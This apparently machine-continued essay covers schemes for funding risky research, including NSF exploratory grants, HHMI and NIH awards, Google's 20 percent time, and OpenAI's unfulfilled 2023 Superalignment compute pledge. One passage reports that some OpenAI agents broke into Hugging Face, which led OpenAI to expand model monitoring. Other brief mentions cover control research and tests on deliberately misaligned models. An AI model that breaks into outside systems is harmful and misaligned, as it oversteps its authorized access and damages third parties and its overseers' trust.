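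The citation evidence has a similar problem. Wagner and Alexander drew their random sample only from projects whose grantees had said that their papers were highly cited. They also counted citations to the papers that cited the original work. One SGER paper had 294 direct citations and 14,063 of these indirect ones. We can learn little about the grant from the larger number, because a single popular article that mentions the original paper in passing can add thousands.

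The evaluation had no comparison group, which Wagner and Alexander argue ruled out a randomised trial or anything close to one. It was certainly too late for a trial by 2007, but they could have checked how often ordinary NSF grants from the same years and fields led to highly cited papers. That would have given some idea of whether one in ten was unusual. Instead they used a figure from the US National Academies, which suggested in 2007 that about 3 percent of research projects could be expected to have transformative results.

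Wagner and Alexander thought the success rate was suspiciously high. They suspected that officers were still averse to risk and still chose projects that were likely to succeed. At least one of the successful projects they showcased fits this description. A biologist used a microscopy technique from physics to watch molecules move across cell membranes. The tools were well understood, and both the researcher and the officer already expected them to have advantages over the existing ones.

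The survey gives some idea of how many grantees were trying to avoid a panel. About a quarter said an extremely important reason for seeking a small grant was that reviewers would have found their idea too risky, too new, too controversial or too contrary to accepted thinking. Wagner and Alexander also asked whether a version of the project had already been rejected, but they don't report the answers, which would be better evidence.

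If the success rate is accurate, though, it isn't a fault. A project with a 10 percent chance of a transformative result is a better bet than one with a 1 percent chance of the same result, and officers should fund as many of the first kind as they can find. But they may have stopped too soon. The ideas they passed over were probably less promising than the ones they chose, but if one grant in ten was transformative, the next few hundred might well have been worth funding too.

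### Why officers spent so little

NSF allowed its programmes to spend up to 5 percent of their budgets on SGER. An NSF review in 2001 found that the grants made up about 0.6 percent of the agency's operating budget, roughly an eighth of the permitted share. Officers were not required to spend more, but it is odd that they used so little of what NSF allowed them.

One likely reason is that the money came out of each programme's ordinary budget. NSF allowed officers to fund risky ideas but set aside no money for the purpose, so SGER wasn't quite a discretionary reserve. An officer who wanted to spend $50,000 on an untested idea had to take it from proposals that reviewers had praised, and there are always plenty of those. In 2021 NSF declined nearly 1,500 proposals, requesting $1.7 billion in total, whose ratings were at least as high as the average for funded ones.

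The officer also takes more personal responsibility for a risky SGER project, because nobody else has endorsed it. If a highly rated project fails, the officer can point to the reviews. Wagner and Alexander suspect that NSF did not reward officers for taking risks.

Small grants also take a lot of work for the money. To spend the equivalent of one $600,000 research grant, an officer would have had to discuss, assess and process about ten SGER projects. Lang (2024), in *Micro-ARPAs*, thinks the most plausible explanation for why such grants are underused is that officers struggle to prioritize them while handling larger ones with higher stakes. He bases this on anecdotes from NSF officers and acknowledges that nobody has studied the question properly.

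Some officers may not have seen the need. Many NSF staff told Wagner and Alexander's team in interviews that the agency already took suitable risks through ordinary peer review. If they were right, spending 0.6 percent may have been sensible, and pushing officers to spend more would have produced worse projects. More staff would solve a workload problem, but wouldn't persuade an officer who thinks the panel's choices are better.

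OpenAI's flexible pools of compute might have the same weakness as SGER. NSF's experience suggests that many managers would spend the compute on projects already in the company's main plan, even if nobody told them to.

### EAGER and RAPID

The National Science Board's *Enhancing Support of Transformative Research at the National Science Foundation* (2007) recommended a separate, agency-wide initiative for research that might overturn accepted ideas or create new fields. NSF later replaced SGER with EAGER for exploratory work and RAPID for urgent work. Officers can still make both kinds of award without outside review. In its 2010 budget request, NSF said it was training new officers to support transformative research.

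Arden Bement, then NSF's director, urged officers to spend up to 5 percent of their budgets on the new grants. According to Lang, spending has never come close to that share. Even in 2020, when the pandemic produced a surge of urgent projects, the two schemes together accounted for less than 3 percent of the budget.

NSF publishes the number of applications and awards for each fiscal year. The last column below is calculated from its totals.

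| Fiscal year | EAGER applications | EAGER awards | RAPID awards | EAGER share of all NSF awards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 681 | 493 | 176 | 4.3% |
| 2018 | 666 | 498 | 216 | 4.3% |
| 2019 | 454 | 323 | 142 | 2.9% |
| 2020 | 510 | 427 | 869 | 3.5% |
| 2021 | 375 | 283 | 118 | 2.5% |

Between 2017 and 2021, the number of EAGER awards fell by 43 percent while NSF's total number of awards barely changed. Applications fell about as fast, so officers hadn't become stricter about the ones they received. In the computing directorate, the part of NSF closest to alignment research, EAGER awards fell from 129 to 59.

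In 2021, NSF officers funded 250 of 265 EAGER applications outside the social sciences directorate, which turned down most of its applicants. Officers probably do most of the selection earlier, in conversations like the ones that preceded SGER grants. NSF's figures cover only formal applications, so they leave out any idea that an officer discouraged over the phone. A lab with a similar scheme would need to record those conversations to know what its managers were turning away.

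The jump in RAPID awards in 2020 is some evidence that workload doesn't fully explain underuse. NSF asked for proposals on COVID-19, and its officers made six times as many RAPID awards as the year before. They could evidently process hundreds of small grants when the agency's leaders asked for them and the purpose was obvious. But they may not have been able to sustain that pace, and a grant for studying a pandemic is much easier to defend than one for an idea that sounds wrong.

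Lang wrote in December 2024 that EAGER and RAPID's share of NSF's award budget had fallen further, from about 2 percent in 2013 to barely more than 1 percent over the past few years. Ordinary grants have also become harder to win. NSF funded 19 percent of proposals and made 8,377 new awards in fiscal year 2025, compared with 26 percent and 11,344 in 2021, according to figures reproduced by Monmouth University. An officer who backs an untested idea now has to pass over even more good proposals.

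NSF's leaders say they want to reverse the trend. In *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science*, Brian Stone (2026), the agency's acting director, announced an expansion of short grants with applications of only a few pages and rapid decisions, building on EAGER and RAPID. He argues that researchers can often find out quickly and cheaply whether an exploratory idea has promise. Bement's encouragement in 2009 had little lasting effect, so the expansion may also need a change in who makes the awards or where the money comes from.

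### Officers with only one job

Lang proposes changing both. He would move about half of what NSF normally spends on EAGER and RAPID, or $50 million to $100 million a year, into a separate fund. Each directorate would have a manager, perhaps part-time, whose only job there was to award small, fast grants from the fund. These managers could ask colleagues or outside reviewers for advice but would not have to follow it. Other officers could still make EAGER and RAPID awards from their own budgets. Lang calls the arrangement a "Micro-ARPA", after DARPA and the agencies modelled on it.

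Because the fund could be spent only on small exploratory or urgent grants, officers wouldn't have to take money for them from highly rated ordinary proposals, a choice that probably deters them now. NSF as a whole would still give something up, but its leaders would make that decision once, when they set the size of the fund, instead of each officer making it with every grant. The money would come from what NSF already spends on these schemes, so total spending wouldn't necessarily increase. The fund would mainly keep that spending from falling below a minimum.

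But a dedicated manager might know less about each project. NSF's computing directorate covers all of computer science, and nobody can follow every part of it closely. Wagner and Alexander found that the most fruitful SGER projects came out of a series of discussions between a researcher and a knowledgeable officer. Lang replies that early-stage funding is a separate skill from being a good scientist, and that early-career or community researchers might do it as well as experienced officers. He draws on his experience at the Experiment Foundation, where one half-time employee and a few dozen volunteer funders made about 250 grants in three years. Most were for less than $10,000, and he doesn't compare their results with NSF's.

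A dedicated job would not necessarily make the managers bolder, either. If NSF judged them by their success stories, they could spend the fund on safe projects, as Wagner and Alexander suspected officers had done with SGER. Managers who had to spend the whole fund every year might also run out of good ideas and fund weak ones.

Lang wants NSF to compare the new managers with the existing arrangement and move money towards whichever works better. That would improve on the SGER evaluation, which began only after the period it covered had ended. Faherty (2026) argues in *New Science's Report on the NSF* that nobody can currently judge most proposed reforms of the agency, because funders have run too few experiments and no measure of research quality is widely accepted. MeriTalk reported in August 2026 that NSF plans structured experiments with review methods and funding speed, and NSF has since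 announced an office to study how it funds science.

Some researchers doubt that NSF will use the office for that purpose. Zhang (2026) reports in *Researchers Skeptical of NSF Metascience Plan* that they worry about threats to peer review and political interference in grants. Mary Feeney, a former NSF programme director, told Zhang that such an office would have to be independent and trusted. The concern about interference applies to small grants in particular, because an official who can fund a project without a reviewer's agreement may find it harder to refuse one that a superior favours.

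## Long grants to people and free research time

NSF's officers had to judge every idea they funded, even when the application was only two pages long. A funder can avoid this by choosing a researcher and letting them decide what to work on. An employer can go further and give all its staff some free research time, so that it doesn't have to choose researchers either. Neither arrangement needs an official who can spot promising long shots, and spotting them is probably the hardest part of running a reserve.

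### Howard Hughes investigators and ordinary grants

The best-known evidence comes from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), an American charity that employs leading biomedical scientists while they stay at their universities. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared scientists whom HHMI appointed in the mid-1990s with similarly accomplished scientists on ordinary NIH grants. The two kinds of support differed in several ways.

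| | NIH grant (R01) | HHMI appointment |
|---|---|---|
| What reviewers choose | A project with stated aims | A scientist |
| Usual length | Three to five years | Five years |
| First renewal | As strict as any other | Fairly lenient |
| If renewal fails | The money runs out | Support phases out over two years |

The grants differ less in length than people often assume. The study draws on Manso's theory that people explore more when early failure does them little harm and long-term success is well rewarded. Suppose a new line of research has a 50 percent chance of producing something important within eight years, but only a 10 percent chance within four. If a strict review comes after four years, nine out of ten scientists who try it will have little to show. A sensible scientist with a laboratory to support will therefore choose something else, but could reasonably take the risk if the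 first review were lenient.

HHMI does not pick its investigators at random, so the study needed a good comparison group. Azoulay and his co-authors took 73 HHMI investigators and compared them with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career awards, such as the Pew and Searle scholarships, but had not joined HHMI. They gave more weight to the prize-winners whose careers had looked most like those of future HHMI investigators. Then they measured how much each group's output had changed:

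(HHMI after − HHMI before) − (comparison after − comparison before)

This removes any constant difference between the groups. If HHMI scientists had always written two more good papers a year than the others, those two papers would cancel out.

By the study's preferred estimates, an HHMI appointment increased the number of papers a scientist published by 39 percent, and the number among the most cited 1 percent by 96 percent. The second figure is well known but sometimes misreported. A passage quoted by the blog Nintil says the grants made scientists "96 percent more likely to produce breakthrough work", but the estimate is for the number of highly cited papers, not the chance that a scientist writes one. Some of the increase also came from scientists writing more papers. Dividing 1.96 by 1.39 suggests that an average paper became about 40 percent more likely to reach the top 1 percent.

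HHMI investigators also had more failures. They published 35 percent more papers that were cited less, after adjusting for the papers' age, than their least cited paper from before their appointment. Azoulay and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the investigators were doing riskier research. But the investigators also published 39 percent more papers overall, so the share of failures seems hardly to have changed.

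The evidence on topics is more persuasive. Using standard medical keywords, the study found that HHMI investigators moved further from their earlier subjects than the comparison group did, and worked on newer ones. Rising fame could explain more citations, but it doesn't obviously explain a change of subject.

### What the comparison can't separate

HHMI's selectors may have known things that a publication record doesn't show, such as an unpublished result or a candidate's rapid improvement. If they were good at picking scientists who were about to do their best work, those scientists would have outperformed the comparison group even without HHMI's support. Subtracting each group's earlier output doesn't fix this, because it assumes that both groups would have changed in the same way without HHMI.

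HHMI also gave its investigators more money, and its name probably helped them recruit good students. So even if the appointments caused the whole improvement, nobody can tell from this comparison how much was due to the lenient review. A funder who copied only the five-year term might get very little of the benefit.

In *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023), Kyle Myers and Wei Yang Tham asked professors at large American research universities to imagine receiving a grant that they could spend on any research. They randomly varied the grant's size and length, then asked how it would change the professors' work. Longer grants made professors more willing to pursue risky projects, but only if they had tenure. Long grants seem to encourage risk mainly among people who would keep their jobs if a project failed.

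Changing a grant's size or length by 15 to 30 percent, about the variation that funders offer, changed researchers' chance of choosing any particular strategy by only one or two percentage points. Larger grants made them more likely to expand their existing projects, while smaller ones made them more likely to explore something less related to their current work. Myers and Tham conclude that a grant's design probably matters more for who applies than for what the winners do.

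They also estimated what researchers would give up for more time. In their model, the value of a grant of amount A and duration D is proportional to

A^0.8 × D^0.2

Doubling a grant's money makes it 74 percent more valuable to an average researcher, while doubling its length makes it only 15 percent more valuable. On average, researchers would give up about $50,000 for an extra year.

The grants in the survey were hypothetical, and people may not know how they would behave with real ones. None of them came with a lenient renewal either, so the survey doesn't contradict the HHMI results. But it is evidence against the idea that the length of the grants produced those results. HHMI has since extended its terms from five years to seven, saying that stable support lets researchers take more risk. Judging by the survey, the two extra years alone may not change much.

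Studies of real grants differ on who benefits. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) summarises evidence that early-career winners of European Research Council grants did riskier research than unsuccessful applicants, with no such effect for senior scientists. This is nearly the opposite of the survey result. Perhaps a first large grant lets a young scientist start an independent programme, which is a much bigger change than adding a year to a grant.

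The same paper describes a Japanese comparison of projects that won competitive funding with projects that used money their institutions already had. Competitively funded research was more novel on average, but only among high-status scientists; among low-status scientists, it was less novel. Low-status scientists may have felt they had to propose something safe to win. If so, guaranteed support would be most useful to the people least likely to win a prestigious competition.

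### The NIH Director's Pioneer Award

NIH has tried an approach similar to HHMI's. According to NIH, it began the Director's Pioneer Award in 2004 as an experiment, after biomedical researchers complained that R01 applications discouraged risk by requiring detailed plans and preliminary data. Many also wanted reviewers to weigh an applicant's past innovations heavily.

The award now pays $700,000 a year in direct costs for up to five years, up to $3.5 million in total. NIH doesn't ask for preliminary data, but the research has to be a new direction, and winners must spend at least 51 percent of their research effort on it for the first three years. This last rule is unusual but sensible, because without it a busy scientist could take the money and leave the new project to others in the laboratory.

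In the official evaluations, Pioneer research broadly had more impact than research on R01 grants, and about as much as research by HHMI investigators. The comparison with R01s isn't very informative about the award itself, because NIH chooses people with outstanding records and gives them more money than a normal grant would, so one would expect them to do better than the average R01 holder anyway. The comparison with HHMI is fairer, since both groups are elite, but it shows only that two generous schemes did about equally well.

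The New Innovator Award, a sister scheme for younger scientists, offers a better comparison group. NIH made 115 of these awards between 2007 and 2009, while another 120 applicants scored well in review but didn't get one. NIH hired IDA, a non-profit research institute that advises the US government, to compare the two groups. Both groups had applied for the award and impressed the reviewers, so the comparison removes much of the difference in talent and ambition that confounds the HHMI study. Some difference remains, because the reviewers presumably had some reason to prefer the winners. If NIH had chosen the winners from these 235 applicants at random, as funders do in a partial lottery, it could have measured the effect of the award directly.

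Choosing people can also introduce bias. All nine winners in the Pioneer Award's first year were men. NIH changed the selection process, and women won six of the 13 awards the following year. Without a proposal to debate, a panel looking for a "pioneer" has to rely on reputation and its own idea of what a pioneer is like. Neither is likely to favour a researcher who has spent years on an unpopular idea.

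### Free time at 3M and Google

Companies that give free time to everyone avoid this problem. The manufacturer 3M has let staff spend 15 percent of their paid time on their own ideas since 1948, according to Coding Horror's *Today is Goof Off at Work Day*. People usually justify the rule with the story of the Post-it Note. In 1974 a 3M scientist, Art Fry, wanted a bookmark that would stay put in his hymnal. He thought of using a weak adhesive that his colleague Spencer Silver had invented several years earlier, and he worked on the idea in his 15 percent time.

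Even if every detail is right, the rule accounts for only part of the invention. Silver had found the adhesive during his regular research, while looking for a strong one. Fry's free time helped find a use for something 3M already had and didn't know what to do with. This is a good reason to let people move freely between projects, but we can't tell from one product how often free time leads to useful results. For that we would need to know how many 3M scientists used their 15 percent, what they worked on, and what resulted.

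More is known about Google's 20 percent time, though accounts differ even on what the company promised. ABC News' *Google's 20 Percent Factor* (2008) said staff could spend a fifth of their working hours on anything legal and ethical, including playing pool or sleeping. The founders' 2004 letter to investors, quoted in TeachingEnglish's *20% time!*, instead encouraged employees to spend the time on "what they think will most benefit Google", "in addition to their regular projects".

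It matters whether a 20% rule replaces a fifth of someone's existing work or adds to it. *Thoughts on Google's 20% time*, which Berkun wrote after visiting the company in 2008, reported that work on existing projects didn't stop on Fridays, and that people were expected to follow their ideas without neglecting other duties. Individuals protected the time more than managers did. Marissa Mayer, who had been one of the policy's best-known advocates at Google, later called it "120 percent time".

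Google doesn't seem to have tracked who used its 20% time. A spokesperson told TechRadar that the time was hard to measure because it was unstructured. Laszlo Bock, then the head of human resources, gave a rough figure in his book *Work Rules!*. Business Insider's *The truth about Google's famous '20% time' policy* reports that about 10 percent of employees were using the policy when the company last checked, and that someone with a new idea typically spent 5 or 10 percent of their time on it until it began to show results.

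If both figures are about right, early-stage ideas got between 0.5 and 1 percent of the staff's total time. Even if every participant had taken a full day each week, the total would have been 2 percent. As with NSF's exploratory grants, permission alone doesn't produce much exploratory work, especially when people still have regular work that nobody else will do.

Bock thought the idea of 20 percent time was in some ways more important than the reality. He may be right that offering it shows staff their ideas are welcome, and that could be worth having because it requires almost nothing from the lab. But a lab couldn't count the idea alone as a resource for alignment research.

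### Which products came from free time?

The strongest claim for Google's policy comes from Mayer. In Stanford eCorner's *License to Pursue Dreams* (2006), a talk to students, she estimated that nearly half of the company's recent launches had begun in 20 percent time. She was then the vice president in charge of search products, so she knew the launches well but also had a reason to present the company's culture favourably. Her estimate also counts minor features and major products equally, and leaves out projects that never launched.

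The individual stories are less reliable. eWeek credits 20 percent time with Gmail, Google News and Google Talk. But Paul Buchheit, who created Gmail, has said that building an email product was his official assignment. If the most famous example is wrong, the others need checking too. That is often impossible, because whether something counts as a 20 percent project depends mostly on who is telling the story. An engineer may think of an idea at home, try it out on a quiet afternoon, and get a team six months later.

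There is also little sign that staff used the time for ideas their colleagues expected to fail. Google told TechRadar that managers gave projects "sanity checks" and that some people used the time to try out a project they might join full time. Bock said an idea grew by attracting volunteers. This is a reasonable way to find products people want, but an idea that almost everyone thinks is wrong won't attract many volunteers.

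### A year of freedom or a block of compute

An AI lab could give an alignment researcher either a year to work on whatever they like or a block of compute for one unlikely project. Fellowships in AI safety already give some people such a year.

The HHMI study is weaker support for a free year than it might appear, because a year is only a fifth of an HHMI term and shorter than the NIH grants that the study treats as too short. A researcher who has to find another position afterwards will start thinking about presentable results by about the sixth month, so what happens after the year may matter more than the year itself. A lab that promises researchers their old jobs back and doesn't count a failed year against them for promotion reproduces some of HHMI's tolerance of early failure. It also gives them something like the security that made tenured professors in Myers and Tham's survey willing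 to take risks.

The main advantage of giving researchers time is that they can change their minds. If an idea fails in the second month, a researcher with a free year can drop it and try another, while one with compute for only that idea has little to do except perhaps keep going to avoid losing the allocation. If a researcher can test four independent ideas, each with a 5 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95^4, or about 19 percent. They also don't have to persuade anyone that each new idea is plausible, which for an unpopular idea could easily take longer than the first experiment.

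But many alignment ideas can't be tested without compute. A Google engineer could often build a first version of a product with a computer and access to the company's code. An alignment researcher who wants to know whether a training method works on a large model would have to request compute in the usual way. At OpenAI, that request would be ranked against every other project. Free research time is therefore not much use to researchers if someone else can refuse the experiments they need.

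Compute without time can also fail. If the researcher still works full-time on the lab's main projects, the reserved chips may sit idle for the same reason that most Google staff didn't use their 20 percent time. The lab might then wrongly conclude that nobody had any unusual ideas.

The best mix of free time and compute depends on the research. Suppose a researcher costs a lab $1 million a year and an hour on one chip costs $2.50. A free year then costs as much as 400,000 chip-hours. Someone working on theory should take the whole year, but someone whose idea needs a 100,000 chip-hour experiment would do better with nine months and the chip-hours, which together cost the same. Since researchers often won't know at the start which they will need, a lab could let them exchange some of their time for compute once they have an experiment worth running.

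## OpenAI's pledge of 20 percent of its compute

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its existing compute to research on aligning AI systems much smarter than people. It set up a team called Superalignment to do this research, led by Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. By May 2024 both men had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded the team. People familiar with the team's work say it never received close to the promised amount. OpenAI says that its promise covered the whole company and that it was keeping that promise.

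OpenAI's pledge is the best-documented attempt to reserve compute for alignment research inside an AI lab. OpenAI never meant the compute for ideas that most experts expected to fail, so the pledge is mainly evidence about whether a lab will provide the compute it has promised.

### The wording

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) contains two versions of the pledge. At the top, OpenAI announced a new team and said it was dedicating 20 percent of the compute it had "secured to date" to "this effort". Further down, it committed the same share "over the next four years to solving the problem of superintelligence alignment". OpenAI called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but said it expected many teams to contribute.

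Most readers would take the first version to mean that the team would get the compute, while the second commits the compute to work on a problem, whoever does that work. Leike gave both versions in one sentence later that month, when he told Filan (2023), in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, that the compute would go "to this effort, or to the effort of aligning superintelligence".

People describing the pledge also tended to leave out the words "to date". Wiblin, introducing an interview with Leike for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, said OpenAI would give the project over 20 percent of its computational resources. The South China Morning Post described the pledge as 20 percent of the compute that OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which could easily include chips it had yet to buy.

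### Three ways to deliver 20 percent

In Fortune's investigation *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), a source said nobody had explained how the team's share would be calculated. According to the source, the team didn't know whether it would get 20 percent each year, 5 percent each year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

Suppose the chips that OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could supply 100 units of computing a year. The three readings would then give the team these amounts:

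| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% each year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 5% each year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 1% for three years, then the rest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 |

The most generous reading provides four times as much compute as the others. But if the company's total compute started at 100 units and tripled every year, it would reach 2,700 units in the fourth year, and even 20 units would be less than 1 percent of that. A promise based on compute secured "to date" therefore takes a smaller share of the company's compute as the company grows. It also becomes less useful to researchers who want to study the newest models, which usually take more compute to train.

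### How the team had to ask for compute

About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that OpenAI gave teams compute through a budget it reassessed every quarter. Between budget meetings, researchers with new projects could ask for "flex" compute, meaning chips beyond the budget. Flex compute matters because a surprising result partway through a quarter may call for an unplanned experiment.

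The Superalignment team had to go through the same process. The sources said that its compute budget never came close to 20 percent and that senior managers routinely refused its flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and other executives, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

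So OpenAI seems to have announced an amount without taking any chips out of its normal allocation process. Unlike Hubble's director, Leike had to persuade the same executives who were allocating chips to the company's other work. He had less freedom than NSF's officers, who could approve an exploratory grant themselves.

Kahn's sources disagreed about when the team's compute shortage began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, then a board member, voted to fire Sam Altman, the chief executive. The staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever never came back to work, although he didn't formally leave until the following May. These sources said he had been the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments over compute. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the start.

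If the five sources are right, the reserve depended on one man's standing in the company, whereas Hubble's discretionary time has outlasted several directors because it belongs to the director's post. If the dissenting source is right, even a co-founder who was also chief scientist couldn't get the compute released.

### One or two percent

In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in The New Yorker that the team actually got between 1 and 2 percent of the company's compute. Their sources were four people who had worked on or closely with the team, according to passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*. A researcher on the team said most of that compute was on "the oldest cluster with the worst chips". The researchers believed OpenAI was keeping its better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. When Leike complained to Murati, she reportedly told him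 to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic.

A team's share of a lab's chips can be larger than its share of the lab's computing power if it gets slower chips. Suppose half of a lab's chips are new, and a new chip does three times as much work as an old one. A team that gets 20 percent of the chips, all of them old, has only 10 percent of the computing power.

Two former members of the team have also complained on the record about resources. When Leike resigned, he wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Saunders (2024) told the US Senate that the team's leaders and many of its key researchers had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed.

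Together these accounts are fairly strong evidence that the team got far less than 20 percent, though the exact share is less certain. Everyone who gave a figure did so anonymously, and The New Yorker's four sources may include some of Kahn's. Some of these sources may also have left the company unhappy. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published the actual figure.

The testimony reported so far from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in spring 2026, adds little evidence about the pledge. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), Rosie Campbell, who had worked on a different safety team, told the court that OpenAI had become less focused on research and more focused on products. Under cross-examination, she said that commercial products needed large amounts of computing power but that the company's mission did not necessarily need it, though she was not talking about the pledge.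 The jury found for OpenAI, as KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026) reported, and Musk said he would appeal. His case was about whether OpenAI had abandoned its charitable purpose, so the verdict doesn't show whether it kept its promise on compute.

One possible defence of OpenAI is that such a small team could not have used so much compute. Farrow and Marantz wrote that the promised share was potentially worth more than a billion dollars. The team had about 25 people at the end, so a billion dollars over four years would have been $10 million per researcher per year. A new team might need a year or more to design experiments on that scale, so it would have been reasonable to give it less compute at first.

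But the refused requests show that the team wanted more compute than it was getting. It published some research, including experiments in December 2023 in which a less powerful model controlled a more powerful one. One of Kahn's sources said the shortage had blocked more ambitious ideas. Nobody has published what the team would have tested if those requests had been granted, so it is impossible to say how much good research was lost.

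It is also hard to prove that OpenAI broke its promise, because the four years don't end until July 2027. If OpenAI planned to deliver most of the compute in the fourth year, a team with 1 or 2 percent in May 2024 was on schedule. Murati's reported remark and the closure of the team make that plan hard to believe.

### OpenAI's reply

In July 2024 five US senators wrote to Altman to ask whether OpenAI would honour the pledge (US Senate, 2024). If so, they asked what steps it was taking, and if not, what share of its compute went to safety research. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied that OpenAI would continue to uphold its promise, NDTV (2024) reported. Altman wrote the next day that the commitment was to "safety efforts across the entire company". Neither man said how much of the pledged compute OpenAI had used so far.

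The original wording partly supports this reply. OpenAI had said it expected many teams to contribute, so it could fairly count compute that another team used to work on aligning superintelligence. But it had also described its work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT as separate from the new effort. Altman's version would count that work too, including work the company needed to do anyway to sell its products.

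OpenAI's newer safety measures show how much this could matter. In 2026 it expanded the automated monitoring of its most capable models after some of its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the monitoring uses compute equal to roughly 20 percent of the inference compute it covers, meaning the compute used to run the models rather than train them. This figure is unrelated to the 20 percent in the 2023 pledge.

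Suppose a lab uses 40 percent of its compute for inference that it monitors at this cost. The monitoring takes another 8 percent, which would meet two-fifths of a 20 percent "safety" pledge before the lab ran any alignment experiments. Monitoring may well be a good use of compute, but most of it is running existing safeguards. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not disclose how much of its total compute it monitors. OpenAI did say that it was moving safety and alignment work to its more secure systems first and investing "aggressively" in alignment research, but it did not say what share of its compute that research receives.

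OpenAI could probably work out how much of its compute goes to alignment research, since it appears to track its chips closely by type of model. In August 2026 it put new security restrictions on Astra, a model it had not yet released, and it later published how its chip allocations changed. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, the allocation to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent in a week. Allocations to other models rose by 17.2 percent, which offset about 85 percent of the drop. The figures also show how quickly other projects absorb freed chips, which makes it risky for a team to assume that unused compute will still be there next quarter.

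### Moving safety researchers into other teams

After Sutskever and Leike left, OpenAI moved the remaining Superalignment researchers into its wider research organisation. Critics took this as a sign that the company wasn't serious about safety, but the move may have had advantages. Several AI safety experts told The Information that keeping the team separate might have been a problem all along, partly because separation can create an "us-versus-them" dynamic. Researchers who work beside the people training a model may also find it easier to get a safety method into the training run.

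Jakub Pachocki, who replaced Sutskever as chief scientist, gives this view some support. Pachocki (2026) writes in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI's concrete progress on alignment and monitoring has generally been "very intertwined with general AI progress". One of his examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers and was key to the first AI assistants. Another is monitoring the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, which became possible because of advances in reasoning models.

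The progress Pachocki cites came from research that OpenAI chose to support, though. He also writes that the company increasingly organised its research around a few very scalable directions. Alignment ideas outside those directions would have had less chance to produce progress he could cite.

A lab could spread its alignment researchers across the company and still give them a pool of chips that their new managers couldn't take back. Without a separate pool, spreading them out makes a compute pledge harder to check, because a single training run may serve both safety and the next product.

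### A reserve for one agenda

Even if OpenAI had delivered all the compute, the pledge would have been a poor test of reserving compute for unlikely research, because the team had already chosen its main goal. It planned to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a person, then use large amounts of compute to run that system on aligning more powerful ones. The team also planned to use AI to help people judge work too difficult for them to check alone, and to deliberately train misaligned models to see whether its methods caught them.

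One objection to this ambitious plan, which Filan put to Leike, was that a system creative enough to solve alignment might already be dangerous, and that if researchers knew how to make it safe, they might have little left for it to solve. Leike replied that this was an empirical question. He also thought people could break research into small tasks, so that the system wouldn't need long-term goals of its own.

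Still, OpenAI chose this agenda because its leaders were optimistic about it. An employee with a different idea would have had to persuade Leike and Sutskever, as with any other research managers. OpenAI separately funded some outside researchers through its Superalignment Fast Grants.

The outcome is still discouraging for alignment ideas thought unlikely to work. Superalignment had a public promise and a co-founder in charge, yet it reportedly lost most of its arguments over chips. An idea that most of the company expected to fail would probably have neither advantage.

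On the other hand, a reserve for unlikely ideas could be far smaller than 20 percent. Reserving a tenth of the safety budget in Gan's model would take only half a percent of a lab's compute, and the Superalignment team reportedly got two to four times that much. Murati may have been right that 20 percent was unrealistic, but executives might leave a smaller reserve alone because taking it back would gain them little.

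### The missing terms

OpenAI's pledge lacked most of the terms that would have let anyone check or enforce it:

- a definition of "secured", which could mean only the chips already running or also those on order
- a unit of measurement that took account of the age and speed of the chips
- a minimum amount for each quarter or year
- a rule for which work counted and which teams could claim the compute
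- a person who could allocate the compute without approval from the executives in charge of the ordinary budget
- a regular public account of how much compute alignment research had used
- a penalty for falling short, and someone outside the company's management who could impose it

The pledge had no rule for what counted toward it, so Altman could describe it in 2024 as a commitment to safety in general. The senators' letter carried no penalty for a vague answer. The researchers could resign or appeal to the executives who had already refused them.

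## Unpopular alignment research: who funds it and how it has fared

OpenAI publicly promised compute to its Superalignment team, whose agenda the company's leaders liked. Researchers with less popular ideas have had to find support elsewhere or do without. A compute reserve would help them only if a lack of compute is holding them back, and the histories of a few unpopular directions suggest that it often isn't.

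### Where alignment researchers work

Experiments on AI systems, mostly language models, have come to dominate alignment research, according to *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025). It is harder to say how concentrated the field is within that experimental work. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimated that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety, twice as many as in 2022, and assigned each organisation to one category. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* sorted the year's papers and blog posts by research agenda. The table gives totals from each source for a few directions.

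| Direction | People in active organisations | Papers and posts listed |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) | 122 | 202 |
| Evaluations (testing what models can do and tend to do) | 100 | 183 |
| Control (getting safe work out of a model that may be hostile) | 11 | 22 |
| Agent foundations (the mathematics of goal-directed systems) | 8 | 10 |
| Monitoring a model's written reasoning | 4 | 17 |
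| Safety of AI that works like a human brain | 1 | 6 |

These numbers are rough because McAleese guessed them from team pages, LinkedIn and publications. He put all 40 of the Anthropic researchers he counted under interpretability, and all 50 at the UK AI Security Institute under evaluations, though both organisations do other work too. His list also leaves out AE Studio, a software company known for unusual alignment research, so small directions probably have more people than the table shows.

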